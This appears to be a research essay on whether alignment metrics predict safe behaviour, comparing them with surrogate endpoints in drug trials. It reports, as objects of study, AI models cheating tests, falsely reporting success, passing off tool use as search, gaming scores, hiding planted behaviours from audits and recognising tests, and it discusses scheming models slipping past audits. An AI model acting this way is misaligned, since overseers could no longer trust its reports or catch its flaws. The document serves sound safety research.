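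The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this to the user as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, which engineers can probably reduce. The method would also have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it, so developers do not have to think of a failure in advance to find it.

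Rare failures limit the method more severely. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including it.

A realistic simulation can give good evidence about common failures in the next model of a familiar series, so it is too strong to say that nobody knows how scores relate to outcomes. The original argument still holds for failures too rare to sample and for systems much more capable than any that developers have observed in use.

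### Errors in the safety assessment

Someone still has to turn the scores into a decision about release. Bowkis and colleagues describe an "overall safety assessment", which estimates the probability that the next generation of agents is not scheming. It should be calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the systems given a 95% chance of being safe are in fact safe. Because each generation helps to assess the next, an error at one step can affect all the later ones.

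They place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A task is crisp if experts reliably agree on whether someone has done it correctly, as with a mathematical proof. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even if they can't write down a rule for deciding. The dangerous fuzzy tasks are those that people systematically misjudge, which may include deciding what an experiment on a weak model implies for a stronger one.

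People make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in agents' research may be harder to find:

- Training on human approval tends to remove the mistakes that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people would not. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it.
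- Agents that share training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are likely to share mistakes.
- Agents produce so much research that reviewers may have to hurry and may not see how the results depend on one another.
- The case for the safety of a very advanced system may rest on arguments that people cannot follow.

The evidence for these reasons is mostly examples. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. Agents therefore do produce misleading work, but the testers caught it because they knew the tasks were impossible. To support the stronger claim, someone would have to measure how many errors reviewers miss in agents' research and in comparable human research.

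Wen and colleagues' experience gives some support to both sides. Their agents gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted, but the researchers found several of these. They also spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. They expect checking to get harder, though, because agents that optimise only for results will eventually produce ideas that people struggle to verify.

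Chen and colleagues reply to Bowkis and colleagues that their kind of research is comparatively safe to automate, because a method's success is measured by benchmarks fixed in advance rather than by anyone's opinion. That is a good answer for the benchmark result, but people still have to judge what the result implies for a different and more capable model.

Developers who rely on an overconfident safety assessment may not have as much time to correct it as physicists had to correct their errors of judgement. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and they gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

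### Ten studies with a shared assumption

An assessment can also be wrong even if every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each providing evidence that a new agent is not scheming. If the papers are independent, together they are very strong evidence. But they might all rely on the same theory of how AI models come to behave as they do, and if that theory is wrong, all ten could be misleading.

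Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that each study gives a favourable result with probability 0.9 if the model is safe and 0.3 if it is not. All ten results are favourable, and before the studies the model was as likely to be safe as unsafe. If the studies are independent, the odds that it is safe are

(0.9 ÷ 0.3)¹⁰ = 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that an assumption behind all ten studies is false, and that each study then gives a favourable result with probability 0.9 whether or not the model is safe. The odds become

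0.9¹⁰ ÷ (0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰), or about 10 to 1

The estimated chance that the model is unsafe has risen from one in 59,000 to one in 11, although the results are the same.

| Favourable studies | Odds of safety if independent | Odds with a 10% chance that a shared assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 4 | 81 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 10 | About 59,000 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
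| 20 | About 3.5 billion to 1 | 10 to 1 |

Further studies cannot raise the odds in the last column above 10 to 1, because an unsafe model has a 10% chance of facing tests that cannot detect the problem. After the fourth study, more studies of the same kind add almost no evidence. Agents can produce such studies quickly, so the evidence may look overwhelming when it is not.

Different evidence would help much more. If five of the ten studies relied on one assumption and five on another, each with an independent 10% chance of being false, the odds would be about 93 to 1. If all ten shared a single assumption, reducing its chance of being false from 10% to 1% would raise the odds to about 100 to 1.

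Real studies usually overlap only in part, so the calculation shows a bad case, but shared flaws do occur. The agents run by Wen and colleagues found that the most frequent answer to a mathematics problem in their data was often the right one. Methods that exploited patterns like this also did well on test questions meant to differ from the training data, so those questions did not expose the shortcut.

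Agents' methods can also be very similar. In Chen and colleagues' work, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. If that technique has a hidden defect, nearly all of those methods share it.

A Phase II trial is valuable partly because it does not depend on the assumptions behind the laboratory tests. More laboratory experiments on BEN-2293 would probably have kept giving good results, and only the trial in patients revealed the problem.

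### The case for automating the checkable part first

Supporters of automation accept much of this and argue that agents can help solve it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith proposes starting with research that people can check by experiment, then using a large amount of it to improve how everything else is checked. His goal for this stage is an AI system that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. Building one is much easier than making a superintelligence safe, and the system could then help with the harder problem.

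Carlsmith suggests experiments that test methods of checking AI research. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then ask physicists from other fields to recover those results with the model's help. The physicists could not judge the answers unaided, but the experimenters would know the right ones. If, for example, the physicists succeeded when they watched two AI models debate the question, that would be evidence that debate helps people judge work beyond their expertise.

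He would use a similar method to study how training carries over to harder problems. Researchers could train a model on problems of difficulty 1, see how well it handles difficulty 2, and use the result to predict its performance at difficulty 3, where nobody can check the answers.

This is an advantage over drug development, where nobody can create thousands of diseases with known cures to find out which laboratory tests predict success. But applying the findings to research that people can't verify is still an extrapolation. Progression-free survival looked like an almost perfect surrogate in colorectal cancer until new treatments changed the relationship. A method of checking AI research could similarly work at every level of difficulty where people can verify the results, then fail on slightly harder problems.

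Bowkis and colleagues press this objection, pointing out that researchers cannot directly measure how well training carries over to a task they cannot evaluate. They also think that methods such as debate do not yet handle correlated evidence, because they break a question into parts and lack a good way to recombine uncertain answers that depend on one another. But they recommend experiments much like Carlsmith's, using finished research that a model has not seen. Carlsmith accepts that combining varied evidence into a safety assessment is partly conceptual work. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether checks that work on questions with known answers will also work on questions without them.

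Leike adds that people will be able to read and understand the work of a human-level AI researcher, because alignment research is their own field. He concedes that this means alignment is "on easy mode" for now. He expects many current methods not to work in the same way once people can no longer follow what models do on many tasks.

Wen and colleagues conclude that if agents can propose and test ideas, designing evaluations becomes the bottleneck, and that people should look for measures that agents can optimise without overfitting. Scannell and Bosley found something similar for drugs, where a more valid test usually helps more than having more candidates.

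However, replying to the argument from drugs this way means granting its main point. If the hard part is finding scores that deserve trust, raising the existing scores does not solve it. Cotton-Barratt also expects agents to take over measurement late. He concludes that people should now give more priority to specifying what to measure, because automated experiments will probably arrive anyway as a by-product of automating capabilities research.

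### Where drugs and AI models differ

The comparison with drugs makes alignment look harder than it is in some ways and easier than it is in others.

| | Drug development | Alignment research | Which field has the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for one experiment | About three years for Phase II | Often minutes or hours | Alignment |
| Repetition | Doctors cannot rerun a patient's illness | Researchers can copy a model and rerun it | Alignment |
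| Observation in use | Doctors report some of the harm they see | Developers can sample a million conversations | Alignment, for common failures |
| Late test before general use | Trials in patients | None for catastrophic failures | Drugs |
| Stability | Human biology stays the same between trials | New models arrive every few months | Drugs |
| Recognising a test | A drug cannot | A model often can | Drugs |
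| Cost of a missed failure | Harm to patients until withdrawal | Possibly a catastrophe | Drugs |

Carlsmith considers empirical alignment research unusually well placed even among the sciences, because researchers can examine a model's behaviour and internal workings at computer speed. This advantage may be smaller for the failures that matter most. Chen and colleagues note that some harder failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so researchers would need many long runs to observe them reliably. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is usually quicker.

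Old evidence about AI models becomes less useful because the models keep changing. A link between a test and an outcome in one generation may not hold in the next, whereas trials of blood pressure drugs from decades ago are still relevant to patients today. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during a single release than from one release to the next, though changes in the standing instructions that OpenAI gives its models may explain some of this.

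Drug trials face a problem similar to that of AI models recognising tests. Patients may report feeling better because they know they are being treated, so investigators give some of them a placebo and don't tell any of the patients which treatment they are getting. Realistic simulations similarly make it harder for AI models to recognise a test. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 classified almost all the conversations from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones.

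Some evidence also suggests that test recognition distorts results less than feared. Leike reports that Anthropic found and removed training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to recognise tests. The model then recognised them less often and behaved better. He concludes that recognition explains only a small part of the recent improvement in audit results for Anthropic's models.

Alignment research lacks a late test, which is a more serious difference. When a drug fails in Phase II, the system has worked, because the failure stops an ineffective drug from reaching the public. If AI-designed drugs pass Phase I more easily and then fail in Phase II as often as other drugs, the companies lose money, but patients in general are no worse off. An alignment method that does well on benchmarks and audits may go straight into a system that millions of people use.

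Developers can create a partial substitute by releasing a system in stages, first to their own staff, then to a few customers and then to everyone. Leike expects AI systems to become full alignment researchers through many small improvements, which would let developers adjust their safeguards along the way. Staged release works if dangerous behaviour appears first in a mild form, but it would not catch a scheming model that behaved well until it could do serious damage. Griffin therefore treats how smoothly models change as one of the main disagreements behind the debate.

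The stakes also determine how much evidence is enough. Under the rule given earlier for early drug approval, even a small chance of success can justify releasing a drug for a deadly disease, because the possible benefit far exceeds the possible harm. For AI the balance may be reversed. If releasing an unsafe AI system would do 100 times as much harm as a safe one would do good, the developer needs to be more than 99% sure that the system is safe. Ten independent studies that together give odds of 59,000 to 1 would meet that standard, but if the studies share a doubtful assumption, the odds fall to 10 to 1, or 91%, which is too low.

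## How to test whether an alignment metric predicts safe behaviour

Medical statisticians check a surrogate endpoint by comparing drugs' effects on it with their effects on patients across many trials. Alignment researchers can check a metric in much the same way by comparing training methods instead of drugs. They would measure how much each method improves the metric and a later result closer to deployment, then see whether the first gain predicts the second.

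Only a comparison between training methods would reveal whether a method raises the score on an honesty metric without making the model more honest. Comparing individual replies is quicker, because a model can produce thousands of them in an hour, but it would miss this problem. Even if high-scoring replies are usually the honest ones, a training method could raise the score by making the model sound more careful.

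### A regression on training methods

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the base model, the metric and the later result, and write down how to measure them.
2. Collect methods from the whole range of metric scores, including poor ones, and from several families of technique.
3. Train the model several times with each method, and measure both gains against the untrained model.
4. Fit a line that predicts the later gain from the metric gain, and report R² and the smallest metric gain that predicts any later gain with confidence.
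5. Leave out one family of methods at a time and check whether a line fitted to the others predicts its results.

The last step matters because agents often produce many variants of one idea, and a hundred variants may provide little more evidence than one.

This example uses invented numbers. The metric gain is the share of a benchmark gap that a method closes, and the later gain is the drop in the rate of harmful behaviour in an independent audit, both in percentage points.

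| Method | Metric gain | Later gain | Method | Metric gain | Later gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −3 | G | 35 | 8 |
| B | 10 | 4 | H | 40 | 15 |
| C | 15 | 2 | I | 45 | 19 |
| D | 20 | 9 | J | 50 | 14 |
| E | 25 | 5 | K | 55 | 20 |
| F | 30 | 12 | L | 60 | 15 |

The best-fitting line is

later gain = −1.4 + 0.35 × metric gain

and R² is 0.80. For a new method that gains 40 points on the metric, the line predicts a later gain of 13 points, with a 95% prediction interval from 5 to 20. For one that gains 10 points, the interval runs from −6 to 10, so the method might make the model worse. The lower end of the interval reaches zero at a metric gain of about 26 points. Smaller gains on this benchmark are not good evidence of any improvement in the audit.

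Twelve methods are too few to show that the metric is a good predictor. The 95% interval for R² runs from 0.44 to 0.94, so the metric's validity would be "unclear" by the German cut-offs for surrogate endpoints. With the same R², it would take about 100 independent methods to raise the lower end to the 0.72 that those cut-offs require. Drug developers could never run that many trials of one surrogate, but AI agents can produce the methods quickly. In the single-benchmark jailbreak experiment by Chen and colleagues, three teams of agents proposed 1,188 methods and trained and scored 453 of them. Measuring the later result would take the most resources. Chen and colleagues used 100 audits per method when they compared benchmark and audit scores, and at that rate 100 methods would need 10,000 audits.

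Auditing only the most promising methods would save money but distort the result. With only the four highest scorers in the table (I to L), R² falls to 0.07 and the line slopes slightly downwards. The metric then looks useless, although it separates good methods from bad ones well. Even if the original line held equally well at the top, the expected R² among these four would be only about 0.30, because their metric gains are similar and the audit is just as noisy.

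An R² of 0.80 does not justify choosing L over I, because most of it comes from the difference between poor methods and decent ones. Automated researchers spend most of their time on methods that score near the top of the range, so developers also need a separate, large sample of high-scoring methods to test whether further gains on the metric predict safer behaviour.

### Studies that have measured such links

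The closest examples come from research on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) introduced a benchmark for reward models and compared its scores with two later results. For the first, the researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt and kept the one a reward model scored highest. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers.

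The second test used 17 of the reward models to train a language model by reinforcement learning. Very low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 worked about equally well. Some of the highest scorers did badly because they had been built from a different base model than the model being trained. A developer could therefore rely on the benchmark to choose among finished answers but be misled when using it to plan training. The results after training also came from tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, so the study provides little evidence about safety.

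*R-Align* (2026) compared two metrics for reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. Accuracy, or how often the reward model chose the right answer, had a correlation of 0.37 with the performance of language models trained on its judgements. A stricter score, which also took the reasons into account, had a correlation of 0.95. The correlation for accuracy may be low partly because the reward models' accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, the same problem as with the four top methods above. The stricter score was more useful because it could still distinguish between these models. An earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that some plausible metrics had almost no correlation with people's ratings of the trained models. It also suggested that a reward model's worst scores may predict results better than its average, since a language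 model in training can exploit any weak area.

For safety, the best data come from OpenAI's work on predicting misbehaviour before release. Williams and colleagues compared successive model releases instead of training methods. OpenAI's challenging prompts were much worse than simulated deployment at predicting the direction of larger changes, and three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. Every model had a perfect score on those prompts, so the scores could not predict the changes in real use, where the rate went from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, then to 0.8 and 4.6.

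The two tests look more alike in a regression on the same data. The paper lists 27 changes in the rate of some kind of disallowed content between one release and the next. In 23 of these, the challenging prompts found failures in both models, and across those 23, R² on a logarithmic scale is about 0.3 for each test. This figure is rough, because the data cover only three changes of model and some rates rest on a handful of cases. It still suggests that neither test predicts the size of a change well, and that the challenging prompts are more informative than their record of predicting its direction implies.

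### What could serve as the later result

No later result available today is the downstream outcome itself, so each candidate is a better proxy at most.

| Later result | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Audit by a separate team | The method's developers have not tuned it to the audit | The audit may miss the flaw, or use the same AI judges as the metric |
| Models with planted flaws | Researchers know the right answer | Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones |
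| Misbehaviour in real use | It measures what deployed models do | It comes after release and misses rare failures |
| Retest on the next generation | It tests whether the method survives a change of model | It takes months, and the next generation is only slightly more capable |
| Completed research problems | The correct conclusion is known | It tests research judgement, and a model may have seen the answer |

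Researchers can test how well an audit works by planting flaws for it to find. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour by training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit to the behaviour. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it.

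The agent found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58% with the best tool. Giving it summaries of Petri audits lowered its success rate slightly, to 30.9%, partly because Petri's default scenarios concentrate on dramatic acts of sabotage and the agent followed those leads. The agent was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger auditor would probably do better. But an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety if the auditor would often have missed the flaw.

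The agent's success rate depended heavily on how researchers had planted the flaw. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. An audit that works on one kind of planted flaw may therefore fail on another, and nobody knows which kind most resembles the flaws of future models. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that this kind of narrow training leaves traces that a naturally acquired flaw might not.

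Their models also show how to catch a bad metric. After being trained not to confess, the models admitted to their hidden behaviours much less often but still engaged in them. A safety metric based on asking models about their faults would have shown a large improvement. Researchers who planted the flaw can trigger it directly and see that it remains.

Misbehaviour in real use is the most direct evidence, provided that developers count the right things. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) points out that companies already track clicks, retention and completed tasks, but these measure whether a product serves the company's goals, not, for example, whether users can check what the model tells them. Outsiders also lack access to private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 as a substitute.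 It correctly predicted 63.9% of the time which of two models would misbehave less, which is better than guessing but too weak to support a release decision.

Retesting a method on the next generation of models requires a control group. If the new model behaves better after training with the method, the improvement may come from the model rather than the method. Developers should compare a copy trained with the method to one trained without it. *RewardBench 2* found problems with mismatched base models, which is a good reason to expect some methods to fail this test.

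Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research problems that scientists finished after a model's training data ends. Researchers could then test whether a metric of research quality favours agents that reach the right conclusions. But a date alone is a weak safeguard. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) asked AI models to forecast which Phase III cancer trials would stop early. Given a random pair of one stopped and one completed trial, GPT-5.5 ranked them correctly about 84% of the time on the main test, but only 65% on 136 trials that ended after its training data. Claude fell from 90% to 72% on the same trials, although its training data extended past the end of most of them. Memory is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop, and the later trials may have been harder to forecast.

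Testing a system on unpublished work more reliably prevents it from recalling results it has already seen. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested a system that predicts which of two research ideas will work better, and included projects with unpublished results. Such projects are scarce, and each is a clean test only until its results appear.

Some metrics have no usable later result to test them against. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines six metrics for tools that break a model's internal activity into simpler features. Nobody knows what the true features are, so the paper checks for properties that any good proxy should have. Such checks can expose a bad metric, but a metric that passes them may still predict nothing.

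### Safety scores that follow general capability

A metric can also predict a later result only because more capable models tend to do better on many tests. The two scores may then rise together without having anything else in common.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how common this was. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, which was the weighted combination of ordinary benchmark scores that varied most across the models. They then correlated this score with the models' scores on safety benchmarks, where a higher score meant safer.

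| Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognising moral considerations) | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench (answers that people would prefer) | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs (social stereotypes) | 0.29 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks rose closely with capability. A company could raise those scores by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". The negative correlations indicate problems that grew worse as models became more capable. A low correlation does not make a benchmark good, since random scores would also correlate weakly with capability.

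These models are now old, and later work suggests that such correlations are unstable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran several agent-safety benchmarks on models from 2024 and 2025. Two of the benchmarks seemed to conflict across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation across 18 models was 0.02. When the team repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5.

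They also found scoring rules that rewarded the wrong thing. On one benchmark, a program that labelled every record "unsafe" would have outscored five of 21 real models. On another, which measures whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, Llama-3.1-8B got the highest safety score despite being one of the weakest models. That benchmark counts a failed attempt at harm as safe, so a model can score well because it lacks the ability to complete the tasks.

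The usual correction is a partial correlation, which removes what capability can explain from both scores. If r is the correlation between the metric (M) and the later result (L), and C is capability, then

partial correlation = (r(M,L) − r(M,C) × r(L,C)) ÷ √[(1 − r(M,C)²)(1 − r(L,C)²)]

Suppose a metric has a correlation of 0.6 with the later result and 0.8 with capability, and the later result has a correlation of 0.7 with capability. Controlling for capability, the partial correlation between the metric and the later result is only 0.09, so the metric adds almost nothing to the prediction from a capability test. Wang and colleagues found one link that remained after this kind of correction, a correlation of 0.72 between the harmful-task benchmark and a separate jailbreak test. The interval was wide (0.17 to 0.97), and both tests measure willingness to help with harmful requests.

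Comparing training methods on one base model avoids much of the problem, because every method starts from the same level of capability. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep doing this once a benchmark becomes popular, and describe how image recognition researchers gradually stopped following a similar rule. A method can also change capability, so the regression should include that change as a second predictor.

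Correcting for capability can hide real improvements in safety, such as when a model causes fewer accidents because it understands instructions better. A developer who only wants to predict behaviour can use the uncorrected link between the metric and safe behaviour. Deciding whether a safety technique caused an improvement requires the corrected link.

### Rules of evidence from medicine

Drug regulators require developers to commit to their plans before a trial, because anyone who sees the results first can choose an analysis that favours the drug. Chen and colleagues applied this rule to their agents, which could not edit a method's description after seeing its score. Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 in advance. They revised the forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes, and the revised forecasts beat the challenging prompts (p = 0.006).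 They then found errors in the figures used for comparison. Correcting these weakened the result to p = 0.047, and they say that readers should not treat it as confirmatory. Under this rule, researchers who discover an honest mistake must either leave it uncorrected or give up part of their claim.

Publishing failures is essential for the regression, because a literature of only successful methods would have the same defect as the four top methods in the example. But publishing them can embarrass developers, who also have to pay to audit methods they will never use. Some failed methods could also teach others how to make a model more dangerous or fool a test. For those methods, developers could give the full results to a government institute and publish only the scores.

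Several metrics are better than one if their errors differ. Suppose two metrics each have a correlation of 0.6 with the later result. Either alone gives an R² of 0.36. Together they give an R² of 0.60 if the correlation between them is 0.2, but only 0.40 if it is 0.8. Alignment metrics may well be closer to the second case. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 37 behaviours and found that models which did well on one tended to do well on the others. That may reflect a general tendency to behave well, but shared judges or general capability could produce the same pattern. Each extra metric also takes work to build. It gives researchers another chance to find a flattering score, so they should decide beforehand how to combine the scores.

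The last rule is provisional acceptance, modelled on accelerated approval. A developer could adopt a training method when its metric gain exceeds the threshold from the regression, but only for limited uses and with a confirmatory test already under way. The developer would set a deadline and a result that would end the method's use. The test should measure behaviour in conditions close to deployment. Otherwise the method may gain full acceptance by improving a second benchmark, as some cancer drugs have gained full approval by improving a second surrogate.

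For common failures, confirmation could be much faster than in medicine. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's behaviour from seven to 21 days after release, in a sample of about 700,000 replies. Users are still exposed to any fault in the meantime. Withdrawing a training method is also harder than withdrawing a drug, because the method's effects remain in the model. The developer would have to retrain the model or return to an older one, and could not recall a model whose weights it had published.

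### Systems far more capable than today's

The most serious objection is that none of these results can validate a metric for systems far more capable than any that exist. Bowkis and colleagues note that researchers can reliably test their techniques only on models weaker than people, whose misbehaviour is often easy to catch because the models state their intentions in writing. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show what would happen after a sudden change in what models can do. A metric might have an R² of 0.95 in every generation so far and fail in the first generation whose models can recognise and defeat the test.

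Developers can reduce the gap by repeating the regression on each new generation and checking whether the previous regression line predicts the new results. If the slope shrinks from one generation to the next, that would be a warning to stop relying on the metric. A stable slope would justify some confidence about the next generation if the change is small, but much less if it is large.

A metric that predicts safe behaviour in present models may not predict it in more capable ones, but testing it on present models can still show that it is a poor guide. If gains on the metric do not predict better behaviour in these models, developers have little reason to expect them to do so in more capable ones. They can then discard the metric before agents spend thousands of hours raising it.
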